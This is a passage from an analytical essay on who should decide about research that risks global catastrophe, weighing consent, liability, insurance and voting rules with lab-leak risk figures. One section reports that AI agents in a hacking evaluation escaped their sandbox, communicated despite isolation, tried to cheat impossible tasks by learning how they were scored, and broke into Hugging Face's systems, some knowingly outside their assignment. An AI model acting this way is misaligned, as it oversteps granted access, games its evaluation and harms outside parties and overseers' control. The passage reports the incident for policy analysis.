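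The result is much worse if all the benefits stay at home. The nurse objects to a 1 in 100 million chance of death, while one scientist might lose several years of work under a ban. Since objections don't add up, only the stronger of the two counts, and that seems to be the scientist's. The world would then accept 80 expected deaths to protect several years of one scientist's work. A contractualist could plausibly reply that the nurse also has a complaint about unfairness, but the argument would then rest mostly on fairness, which moves the theory closer to Hansson's.

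Other contractualists compare objections after the outcome is known, or *ex post*. Someone who died in the pandemic would have a far stronger complaint than a disappointed scientist. But some pedestrian is certain to die if a country allows driving, so this approach could again forbid ordinary activities. One response is to weight the complaint by the chance that anyone will die.

| How to weigh the strongest objection | A year of American driving | The test project |
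|---|---|---|
| Each person's own risk beforehand | About 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| A death, discounted by the chance that anybody dies | Almost full weight | One-millionth of full weight |
| A death, with no discount | Full weight | Full weight |

Under either of the first two methods, the objection to driving is at least thousands of times stronger than the objection to the project, though driving may still pass because most people benefit a lot from it. This comparison is flawed because contractualists don't add deaths together, so a pandemic that kills 80 million people counts no more than a single road accident. They avoid adding harms together to stop majorities from sacrificing individuals for small gains, but this also leaves them with little to say about the size of a catastrophe.

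Another objection to the *ex ante* approach is that it seems to allow compulsory, lethal experiments on a few people picked at random if a large population would gain from them, since each citizen's chance of being picked would be tiny beforehand. Johann Frick, who defended the approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), replied that every later step needs a justification too, and that nobody could justify the next step to the victims once the lottery had picked them. The test project passes Frick's requirement because nobody knowingly kills a particular person at any stage.

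### Everyone affected, or everyone governed

People might have a claim to take part in a decision even if they have no right to block it. Under the all-affected principle, the nurse should have some say simply because the project could kill her.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined what this principle implies in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Suppose a country wants to give a vote on the test project to everyone the decision actually affects. The project puts everybody in Peru at risk if voters approve it and nobody there at risk if they reject it, so nobody can say who was entitled to vote until the vote is over. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since voters could put almost anything on the agenda, that means nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

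Giving everyone in the world a say seems absurd for most decisions, and critics use this against the principle that everyone affected should have one. It is less absurd for unlikely but catastrophic risks, because a pandemic really could reach everyone. Goodin's argument is a stronger objection to creating a separate electorate for each project, which would be small for some experiments and worldwide for others. Someone would have to decide each time who could vote, and the Florida mosquito votes showed how much the result can depend on that decision.

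A rival view holds that only people subject to a decision's authority have a claim to take part in it. Citizens must obey their government's laws and pay its taxes, so it owes them a vote. Nozick argued that merely being affected isn't enough, giving the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband will greatly affect all of them, but none should get a vote on it.

This view gives odd results for dangerous research, though it fits existing democracies well. An American permit doesn't order anyone in Peru to do anything, so the nurse would have no claim to a say, even if the project might kill her. The June ban on using Claude Fable 5 was aimed at foreigners, so they might have had a claim to influence it. The view could therefore give people more say over losing access to a product than over a risk to their lives. Governments have to justify their authority partly because it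 limits how people can live, and a pandemic limits that much more.

Like Resnik, Steel thinks democratic decisions can stand in for consent. Under his version of government by law, researchers who follow the rules of a reasonably democratic state need no separate permission from the community. He also sees no natural way to define a community smaller than the state. For example, a French trial of an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections enrolled gay men, and gay men in general had an interest in the results. But antibiotic resistance could spread to everyone else, so all of France had an interest too.

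Steel stops at the state because it is the broadest body with a good claim to speak for people. But his reasoning about France also applies to people beyond the border, and no elected body speaks for all of them, which is a problem for the test project. For communities that no legitimate government represents, he suggests that researchers can treat the community like an unconscious patient without a family, and ask whether it is better to wait for consent or to act in the community's interests. He thinks a study of heat-reflecting roofs in Burkina Faso could go ahead because almost nobody wants to suffer from heat. If researchers are unsure whether a fair process would accept their work, that counts strongly against going ahead. People disagree sharply about how much pandemic risk is worth taking, so the test project looks more like the second kind of case.

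### Future people

If the consent of future people were strictly necessary, no one could build a dam, store nuclear waste or release a new organism. The paralysis problem would return, and it would be worse because waiting wouldn't make it possible to get their consent.

Future people could have a representative consent on their behalf. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise and make recommendations to public bodies but can't veto their decisions. A representative with a veto would face a hard choice over the test project, because people born in 2100 could suffer from a pandemic if it went ahead or from the lack of a vaccine if it didn't. She would have to guess which risk they would prefer, so her consent would be a judgement about their interests rather than their own consent.

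Future people might also have no grounds for complaint. A decision large enough to change the course of history also changes who meets whom and when they have children. Many people born later would not exist without it, so they could hardly say it had made them worse off unless their lives were terrible. If the disaster killed everyone, later generations would never exist to object. An account based on consent therefore gives the least guidance about extinction, where the loss may be greatest. Someone who wants to count that loss needs another reason to do so, such as the value of humanity continuing.

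### Bystanders in medical research

Consent matters most in practice in research ethics, yet the field offers bystanders little protection. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the US federal rules on human research include a duty to minimise risks to subjects but do not mention third parties. OHRP (2021), the US office that oversees protections for research subjects, noted that research without human subjects can also endanger third parties but typically falls outside ethics boards' oversight. An experiment on a virus in a sealed laboratory, for example, may have no human subjects and so fall outside that oversight.

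A volunteer in a trial that deliberately infects people can sign a consent form, but the people she might infect on the way home can't. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who wrote *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018), came across this gap while serving on an expert panel about such trials. Shah said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that there were "scattered protections" for some bystanders but no clear system.

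Steel recounts that a commissioned report on such trials for the Zika virus called for the risk to bystanders who hadn't consented to be close to zero. Lynch (2020), in *Minimal or reasonable?*, considers borrowing the limits that apply to research participants who can't consent. Either approach could work for a trial that might infect a few relatives. With the test project, each person's risk is already close to zero, and the problem is the total risk across eight billion people.

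Bystanders may also have a weaker claim to refuse. In *Using, risking, and consent*, Walen (2020) argues that researchers use their subjects as a means but don't use bystanders. A drug trial needs people to take the drug, but the virus experiment would go just as well if Peru were uninhabited, so the nurse contributes nothing to it. Walen concludes that, at similar levels of risk, researchers need a subject's consent more often than a bystander's, and that a bystander's veto is therefore weaker.

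I think Walen is right, which means the charge that dangerous research "uses" everyone on Earth is mistaken. But people can wrong others without using them, as a drunk driver does, so it may still be unfair to risk the nurse's life for other people's benefit. There is also a practical difference, because researchers can usually replace a person who refuses to join a trial. When a bystander refuses a worldwide risk, nobody can take her place and the research has to stop.

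### The Nuremberg Code and ten laboratories

Lawyers and doctors usually cite the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, for its demand that research subjects consent. Lipsitch and Galvani applied two of its other principles to work on potential pandemic pathogens. These require that an experiment's risks not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem and that its benefits be "unprocurable by other methods". Lipsitch and Galvani thought researchers owe the public, who never volunteered, at least as much as they owe volunteers.

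Their estimate of the risk started from about two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years in American facilities of the type then used for most of this work. One laboratory-year means one laboratory operating for a year, so ten laboratories working for ten years make 100 of them. The chance of at least one infection is then:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The research programme has nearly a one in five chance of infecting at least one worker over ten years. In simple models, the chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak ranges from 5% to 60%. Combining these figures gives the whole programme roughly a 1% to 11% chance of causing an outbreak in that time. An influenza strain that circulated from 1977 is thought to have come from a laboratory accident, which would make it a precedent.

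Even the low end is about 10,000 times the risk in the test project, although an outbreak might stay small or involve a mild strain. Scientists also disputed whether ordinary accident rates applied. Selgelid reports that they argued vaccinating staff and other precautions had made the most controversial bird flu experiments about as safe as work in the highest-security laboratories. That could lower the figures a great deal, but some of those making this argument were scientists who wanted the work to continue.

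The requirement that no safer method exist may be harder to meet than the limit on risk. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) cites an analysis for the US government that found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and health goals in influenza research and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. Evans criticised the US rules of the time, under which a safer method counted as an alternative only if it could answer the same question. Almost any change of method changes the question slightly, so a safer study that would do as much for public health might not count.

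Lipsitch and Galvani's argument doesn't give the people at risk a veto. A project that was important, irreplaceable and safe enough could satisfy both principles even if those people objected. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted an impartial risk assessment and an international discussion that the scientists and funders involved would not dominate.

Selgelid goes further towards public involvement but makes it a matter of degree. He reports a common view that scientists should not impose serious risks on the public without its consent or adequate input, though requiring consent is very different from requiring input. His own framework places each project on a scale from most to least acceptable. A project ranks lower if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody would compensate them. It ranks higher if it reflects citizens' values and their willingness to take risks.

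Selgelid's approach avoids paralysis and captures something a simple yes or no would miss. But he sets no minimum for any of his considerations, so a large enough expected benefit might make up for ignoring everyone abroad. The American rules adopted in 2017, which drew on his analysis, did require a project to meet every one of their conditions, but obtaining consent was not one of them.

### Who judges a catastrophe

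Unless each person at risk must consent, someone has to decide what counts as an acceptable risk or a fair exchange. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the people who study human extinction are poorly suited to decide this alone, because their values are unusual. They describe an influential outlook in the field, the "techno-utopian approach", whose followers want to transform human beings through technology, maximise total happiness, and give enormous weight to the distant future.

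Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. In one survey Cremer and Kemp cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties.

These values can change whether someone supports a line of research. One prominent definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a world that lived peacefully and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered a catastrophe. Someone who accepts this has a much stronger reason to oppose a lasting ban on powerful research than someone who would be content with that world. The disagreement also affects who should speak for future people, since a representative who thinks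 there should be trillions of them will give different advice from one who doesn't.

Cremer and Kemp admit that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. But they argue that experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions, and that it is undemocratic for a small, powerful minority to judge risks to all of humanity. They recommend surveys and deliberation among a much wider range of people. Their criticism applies equally to virologists, AI executives and officials, who are no more typical of the world's population.

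Democratic judgement would answer much of the complaint about who decides, but it would not satisfy someone who insists on individual consent. If a representative group of the world's people heard the evidence and 60% accepted the test project, that would still suggest that about 3.2 billion people would not accept it.

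## The case for making risk-takers pay or insure

A project that puts eight billion people at risk will never get consent from all of them. Supporters of a payment rule would instead charge for the risk, so that funders might decide the research isn't worth the money.

### Why permission is hard to buy

Two American legal scholars, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, set out the reasoning in their 1972 article *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. In one of their examples, a town wants to turn land belonging to many people into a park. Suppose there are 1,000 plots, each worth $8,000 to its owner, and 100,000 townspeople who would each pay $100 for the park. The land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town, so a sale could leave everybody better off. But the town needs every plot, and each owner knows it. If three owners hold out for $1 million each,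 the deal collapses. Townspeople, meanwhile, are tempted to say they don't care for parks and let their neighbours pay.

If a court sets the price and orders the sale, neither problem can block the park. But the court may set the price too low, so that an owner who wouldn't have sold for $50,000 gets only $8,000. Calabresi and Melamed knew this, and still thought an official valuation could be better than a bargain that never happens. A worldwide risk affects eight billion people rather than 1,000 owners, which makes a bargain far less likely.

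Calabresi and Melamed noticed that the people at risk could also be the ones who pay. A factory might have the right to pollute, but its neighbours could make it stop by covering its losses. Under a similar rule for research, foreign governments could pay to stop an experiment. If the experiment were worth $5 million to its funder, stopping it would cost less than a tenth of a cent per person on Earth. But the people in danger would be paying for their own safety, and scientists could make money by proposing alarming experiments.

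### How a charge changes a funder's choice

Farquhar and colleagues described how paying for risk might work in research. An expert estimates a project's risk and converts it into a sum of money. The funder adds that sum to the project's cost, then judges the science as usual. Nobody has to put a number on the benefits, which are much harder to estimate than the risk. An accident has to follow a chain of steps that analysts can study one at a time, but scientists often can't predict what an experiment will find, let alone what the finding will be worth.

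Suppose a funder is choosing between two influenza studies. Study A costs $1 million and has a 1 in 100 million chance of an accident that kills 10 million people. Study B costs $1.2 million and carries no such risk. Without a charge for risk, A is cheaper. But A's expected toll is a tenth of a death, so at $10 million a life, the charge would add $1 million to its cost. A would then cost $2 million, and the funder would pick B unless A's science was worth the extra $800,000. The team behind A might find that $200,000 of extra containment cuts the risk by nine-tenths. That would lower A's total to $1.3 million, close to B's, and make the study safer without anyone having to veto it.

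Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to set the charge. The first is compulsory insurance. A legislature would make laboratories liable for the accidents they cause, even without negligence, and require them to insure against claims. An insurer that set its premiums too low would eventually lose money, and one that set them too high would lose customers. Insurers could also offer discounts for safer equipment.

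The second option is a charge that a public body sets and the laboratory pays before starting work. This doesn't depend on insurers being willing to offer cover, in which they have so far shown only some interest. It also covers the risk that somebody misuses published results, in which case a victim would struggle to prove who was responsible. But scientists and campaigners would both lobby the body, and its staff would lose nothing if they set the charge at the wrong level.

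Universities would complain about the expense, but governments, farmers and patients already subsidise them by paying for the accidents. A government could raise research budgets to cover the new charges, which would keep the total amount of science the same while making dangerous research relatively more expensive. Work might move to countries with no charge, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many researchers to prefer staying at leading laboratories, and suggest that top journals could ask for proof of insurance.

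### The price of one laboratory-year

Attempts to set an actual price usually start from *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014). Lipsitch and Inglesby supported research on dangerous pathogens in general and thought almost all of it could go ahead with little or no pandemic risk, but they objected to experiments meant to create new pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

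They used much the same accident rate and outbreak odds as Lipsitch's paper with Galvani, which together give a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of an outbreak per laboratory-year. Selgelid quotes that range, along with a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2,000 seems to come from multiplying the smaller death toll by the larger probability. Using the smaller probability instead gives 200.

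In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam whose own team had done some of the work in question, disputed the inputs. He calculated that, with his laboratory's extra precautions, an infected worker would probably carry a virus out of it less than once in a million years, and that a pandemic would result about once in 33 billion years.

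| Whose odds | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Charge at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | 2 million | 200 | $2 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million | $14 trillion |
| Fouchier, with the low death toll | 1 in 33 billion | 2 million | 0.00006 | About $600 |
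| Fouchier, with the high death toll | 1 in 33 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.04 | About $420,000 |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates all lead to the same decision, even though the highest is 7,000 times the lowest. Even the lowest would mean a charge of $2 billion a year for one laboratory, which no university could pay, so it would work as a ban. On Fouchier's odds, the charge would be somewhere between the price of a cheap laptop and the size of a modest grant, and the work would go ahead. The outcome therefore depends on whose odds the insurer or official believes.

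Lipsitch and Inglesby answered him in *Reply to “Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets”* (2015). They preferred figures from US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases laboratories, where staff had three known infections in 634,500 hours at the second-highest safety level. That is about a 1% chance of infection per 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time worker's year, and five times the rate they used in their original estimate.

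They also explained that a clean record proves little. American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens reported no accidental viral infections from 2004 to 2010. But by a standard statistical rule, when no infections occur over a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number, so a thousand clean laboratory-years are compatible with a rate of three infections per thousand. Infections had occurred in high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and Lipsitch and Inglesby thought most countries under-reported them.

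Other estimates fell in between. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) used a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic and 140 million deaths as an illustration. That comes to 4,200 expected deaths, or $42 billion. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, in an assessment commissioned by the US government, put the yearly chance of a pandemic from all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. It also estimated that an escaped natural influenza strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Together those figures imply a national bill of $800 million to $800 billion a year.

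Fouchier's precautions may well have made his laboratory much safer than average. His final figure is still hard to accept as a price because, as Ord and colleagues argued about colliders, the calculation itself could be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is badly wrong and that the low estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby is right. The charge then rises from about $600 to about $2 million, nearly all of it for the possibility of error. An insurer would want to be paid for that possibility, but a scientist who is sure of his own safety case would see no need to pay for it.

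A price has one clear advantage over project-by-project approval, because prices can be added up across projects. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that in 2017 were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time can approve all 14 without considering their combined risk. If each laboratory owed $2 billion, the $28 billion total would draw attention to that risk.

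Even if risk-takers have to pay or insure, someone still decides which research goes ahead. Whoever estimates the odds of a catastrophe and sets the value of a life effectively makes that decision, and a nurse in Peru has no more influence over an actuary in Zurich than over an official in Washington.

### Insuring the first $500 billion

The political scientist Roger Pielke proposed a simpler figure, requiring the organisation hosting the research to insure "perhaps the first $500 billion of damages". His four other minimum conditions were a clear path to benefits, no risk-free way to learn the same thing, advance public registration of the project and its location, and a laboratory with a specified level of safety. He liked private insurance partly because insurers would study the danger independently of both governments and researchers.

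At $10 million a life, the policy's $500 billion limit covers 50,000 deaths, one-fortieth of the toll of the mildest pandemic in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. But the limit makes the policy easier to price. Any pandemic in the range would exhaust it, so the insurer needs to estimate only the chance of a pandemic, not whether it would kill 2 million people or 1.4 billion. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's odds, the expected payout is between $50 million and $500 million per laboratory-year, a tenfold spread compared with 7,000-fold without the limit. The expected payout on Fouchier's odds is about $15 per laboratory-year.

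A $50 million premium would stop most experiments, so Pielke's rule could deter nearly as well as the full charge while covering only a small part of victims' losses. Insurers might not be willing to sell the policy, though, because all the world's reinsurers together have capital of well under a trillion dollars, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too.

### Defendants who cannot pay

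*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, analyses the incentives of judgment-proof defendants, those that a court can order to pay more than they own. Suppose a university with $1 billion in assets plans an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage. A safety system that removed the risk would be worth $10 million to society but only $100,000 to the university, which can't lose more than its $1 billion. If the system costs $1 million, the university will rationally leave it out.

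The university has little reason to insure itself voluntarily either, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on strangers. That is the argument for making insurance compulsory. In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when lawsuits control risk better than rules made in advance. Lawsuits work well when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than any regulator could, and badly when the defendant can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape being sued. Both apply to dangerous research, but the problems with lawsuits get worse as the possible harm grows.

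The US government tried to fix this for nuclear power. Insurers wouldn't fully cover reactors in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act required operators to buy as much private insurance as the market offered, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that same year estimated that a very bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so the cap was 8% of that.

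Congress later replaced the government's money with a pool to which every reactor operator must contribute after an accident at any reactor. The pool is now about $16 billion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that operators don't have to set their contributions aside, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk. A liability cap can also encourage too much risk-taking, because operators don't pay for damage above it.

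Removing the cap on liability doesn't ensure that an operator can pay. When the Fukushima reactors melted down in 2011, Japanese law made nuclear operators liable without limit but required only 120 billion yen of insurance per site. The government has since put the total cost above 20 trillion yen. The operator, TEPCO, could not have paid this, so the state lent it money and took a controlling stake.

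Defenders of payment rules usually fall back on a state backstop, in which the government pays what the laboratory cannot. For victims, this is far better than a claim against a bankrupt university. It works if the state is rich, willing and still functioning. A government that compensates its own farmers after a nuclear accident might be less generous to 190 other countries after a pandemic, despite its duty under international law to prevent harm abroad. And unless the state charges laboratories for the guarantee, it is still subsidizing their risk-taking.

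It is better to collect the money for victims before an accident happens. Farquhar and colleagues suggest doing this with *catastrophe bonds*, whose buyers pay up front, earn interest while nothing happens, and lose some or all of their money if the disaster occurs. But investors have put only tens of billions of dollars into the whole catastrophe-bond market, roughly a tenth of Pielke's $500 billion and a tiny fraction of what a pandemic could cost.

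### Harm that no court can trace, or repay

A payment rule that relies on lawsuits works only if someone can prove where the harm came from. Years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. If a laboratory was responsible, it could still win in court because the evidence is incomplete. Making laboratories liable even when they weren't negligent would have helped at Pirbright, where investigators knew which site the virus came from, but it doesn't help when the source is unknown.

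Liability can even make the evidence about accidents worse by discouraging staff from reporting near misses, since a report might raise their employer's premium or be used in a future lawsuit. Farquhar and colleagues would forbid insurers to raise premiums after a reported accident. That protects reporting, but insurers would have to ignore some of the best information about which laboratories are careless.

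An advance charge avoids the problem of proof, since the laboratory pays for the risk whether or not anything happens. It also works for extinction, where the threat of damages wouldn't deter anyone because nobody would be left to pay or collect them. The charge for a one in a billion chance of extinction would be $80 million today (eight expected deaths at $10 million each), which is large enough for a funder to notice. That sum leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, so somebody who thinks their absence is the main loss will consider the price far too low.

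A charge doesn't by itself compensate the people put at risk. If the US Treasury collects it, the nurse in Peru gets nothing for her exposure. Nozick noted that delivering tiny payments to everyone would be expensive, so it makes more sense to spend the money on something shared, such as disease surveillance or vaccine stocks that poor countries can draw on. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the charge could help pay for preparedness. Unless the law requires spending abroad, most of the money will probably be spent in the country that collects it.

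The value assigned to a life also matters. Regulators usually base it on what people will pay to reduce their own risks, and poor people can pay less. A funder using national figures would therefore find it cheaper to endanger Peruvians than Americans. Using one figure for everyone removes this bias, but that is a moral choice, which an insurance market would not produce on its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

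In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using AI agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. The case is close to ideal for a payment rule because the experiment harmed an outsider, and the company responsible was known, admitted what had happened, and could afford to pay.

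The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

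OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR said that the company had been forthcoming, and that it had disclosed every redaction important to its own conclusions. METR also admitted considering the risk that a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators. Lawsuits increase that risk, because anything a company shows an investigator may end up in a legal complaint.

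Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build better defences, and for complete records of what the agents had done. Jacobs reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. According to the Russian news report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), Delangue later described the talks as good, but said that a firm of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with the biggest AI developers. Shavell's worry about defendants who escape suit usually concerns victims who can't identify them, but Hugging Face knew whom to sue and still had good reasons not to.

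At the end of September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group is not seeking damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. It cites a California law, AB 316, under which a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, though a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

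California followed on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also argues that people who use the internet shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is almost the whole economic argument for a payment rule.

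*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), a company spokesman said the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. That may be true, and it is an argument for making all the laboratories pay. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

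The money at stake could be small. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 700 attacking agents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalty would be $3.5 million, but it could be far larger if the judge counted every person whom OpenAI's safety statements misled. The state also wants the company to return money or property it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. But civil penalties go to public funds, not to Hugging Face or the Australian agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents entered in June.

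If Hugging Face sued and won, a court could order the defendant to repay what Hugging Face spent on investigating the attack and repairing its systems. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records, which may be worth more than money to other firms trying to protect themselves. But it can't make leaked information secret again. The many people who depended on Hugging Face and were put at risk but not harmed would probably get nothing, because American courts seldom award money for harm that didn't happen. A company could therefore run many risky experiments and pay only for the one that did damage, whereas an insurance premium or an advance charge would make it pay for the risk of each one.

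Both suits seek an order to stop, which is how a permission rule works. Hacking law already requires permission, since nobody may break into a company's servers and just pay for the damage afterwards. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's permission to enter its systems, but needed no one's permission to run an experiment that might lead to its agents breaking in.

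## The case for a collective decision by votes or citizens' assemblies

Under a collective decision rule, risky research goes ahead when a large enough share of people agree to it. This is a compromise between letting one laboratory decide alone, which leaves everyone else to live with its mistakes, and giving every person on Earth a veto, which would stop almost all risky research. Supporters accept that some people will lose the vote and face a risk they didn't want, because the rule keeps a single objector from blocking a vaccine or a single government from risking everybody's lives.

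That leaves open how large the share should be, whose votes should count, and whether eight billion people need to vote or a few hundred could vote on their behalf.

### The two costs of a voting rule

In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two costs to work out what share of voters should have to agree to a decision.

A group's decision can harm members who didn't agree to it. This harm is highest when any one person can act for the whole group. It falls as the share of members who must agree rises, because fewer people can be outvoted, and it reaches zero when everybody has to agree.

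The second is the time, effort and concessions needed to reach agreement. These are close to nothing when one person can decide. They grow slowly at first as more people must agree, then very steeply near unanimity, because the last few people can hold out for large concessions, like the three owners in Calabresi and Melamed's park example. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

The figures in this table are invented, but the costs follow the pattern that Buchanan and Tullock described. The last column shows what happens if the harm to outvoted people is ten times as large.

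| Who must agree | Harm to outvoted people | Cost of agreeing | Total | Total with ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Half | 40 | 10 | 50 | 410 |
| Three-quarters | 15 | 20 | 35 | 170 |
| Nine-tenths | 5 | 50 | 55 | 100 |
| Everyone | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Of these rules, three-quarters is best for the milder decision and nine-tenths for the more dangerous one. Unanimity is still worse than nine-tenths there, because the effort of winning over the last tenth would outweigh the harm it would prevent. If the harm were a hundred times greater, unanimity would be best. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, and they expected people to want stricter rules for decisions that could hurt them badly.

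They imagined people choosing the rule in advance, before anyone knew which side of later votes they would be on. Those conditions are hard to arrange for dangerous research. American officials already know that their country will host a lot of it, and Peruvian officials know that theirs will host very little, so they would want different rules from the start. The first cost also counts only the harm done by going ahead. A minority that blocks a vaccine causes deaths that have to be counted as well, presumably under the cost of failing to agree.

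### Weitzman's three-quarters rule

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet with reflective particles, might cost around $8 billion a year, according to an estimate cited in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015). A country with a medium-sized economy could therefore do it alone. Countries would want different amounts of cooling, but they share one atmosphere and would find it hard to undo another country's work, so the country that wants the most cooling would decide for everyone. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called this a *free-driver* problem, the reverse of the free-rider problem that makes it hard to cut emissions.

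In his model each person has a preferred level of cooling and loses something for every unit by which the real level misses it. Weitzman supposed that one unit too much costs a person three times as much as one unit too little. Imagine 100 voters and a proposal to raise the level by one unit:

- If 70 want the increase, they gain 70 between them. The other 30 lose 3 each, or 90, so the increase does more harm than good.
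- If 80 want it, they gain 80 and the other 20 lose 60, so it does more good than harm.
- If 75 want it, the gains and losses are both 75.

Raising the level should therefore take 75% of the vote. In general, if the loss from one unit too much is *a* and the loss from one unit too little is *b*, the required share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which here is 3/(3 + 1). When the two mistakes are equally bad, the required share is one half, an ordinary majority.

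The same reasoning applies in reverse, so a quarter of the voters can lower the level. Weitzman proved that the level no vote can then change also minimizes the sum of everyone's losses. Voters in the model can't gain by exaggerating, because the final level depends on how many of them want less and how many want more. A country that wants slightly more cooling gets nothing extra by pretending to want a great deal.

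Weitzman chose the ratio of three to one "somewhat arbitrarily". A more cautious person might want a four-fifths majority, and a less cautious one two-thirds. He also noted that in some situations doing too little might be the greater danger. If too little cooling were three times as bad as too much, a quarter of the voters could impose more cooling on everyone else. A government facing a new epidemic could make the same argument for approving risky vaccine research on a minority vote.

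### Where the formula breaks down

Weitzman acknowledged assuming that losses grow in strict proportion to the size of the mistake, that everyone loses at the same rates, and that all the citizens of a country want the same thing. He admitted that he couldn't strongly justify using the same rates for everyone, but kept the assumption because it led to a clear result.

The formula's first problem is unequal harm. Suppose 80 of the 100 voters gain 1 each from an extra unit of cooling, while the other 20 live where it would disrupt the monsoon and lose 30 each. The increase does 600 units of harm and 80 of benefit, yet it passes easily. If opponents always stood to lose 30 times what supporters gained, the formula would require 30/31 of the vote, or about 97%. As the ratio rises further, the required share approaches 100%, at which point every voter has a veto. But nobody knows the ratio beforehand,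 and every minority would have a reason to overstate it.

The assumption that losses grow in proportion fails when a catastrophe is possible. In the earlier vote with 80 in favour, the gains exceed the losses by 20. If the extra unit also carried a 1% chance of a disaster in which each of the 100 people lost 1,000 units, the expected loss from the disaster would be 1,000, or fifty times the net gain. Voters would reject the proposal if they believed the 1% figure but approve it if they rounded it to zero. A supermajority rule protects a minority whose interests differ from everyone else's, but it gives much less protection against a mistake that most voters share.

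Weitzman's rule also depends on voters being able to change course. A quarter of them could cut the amount of cooling the following year, but they could not undo the escape of a virus.

### One vote per state or one per person

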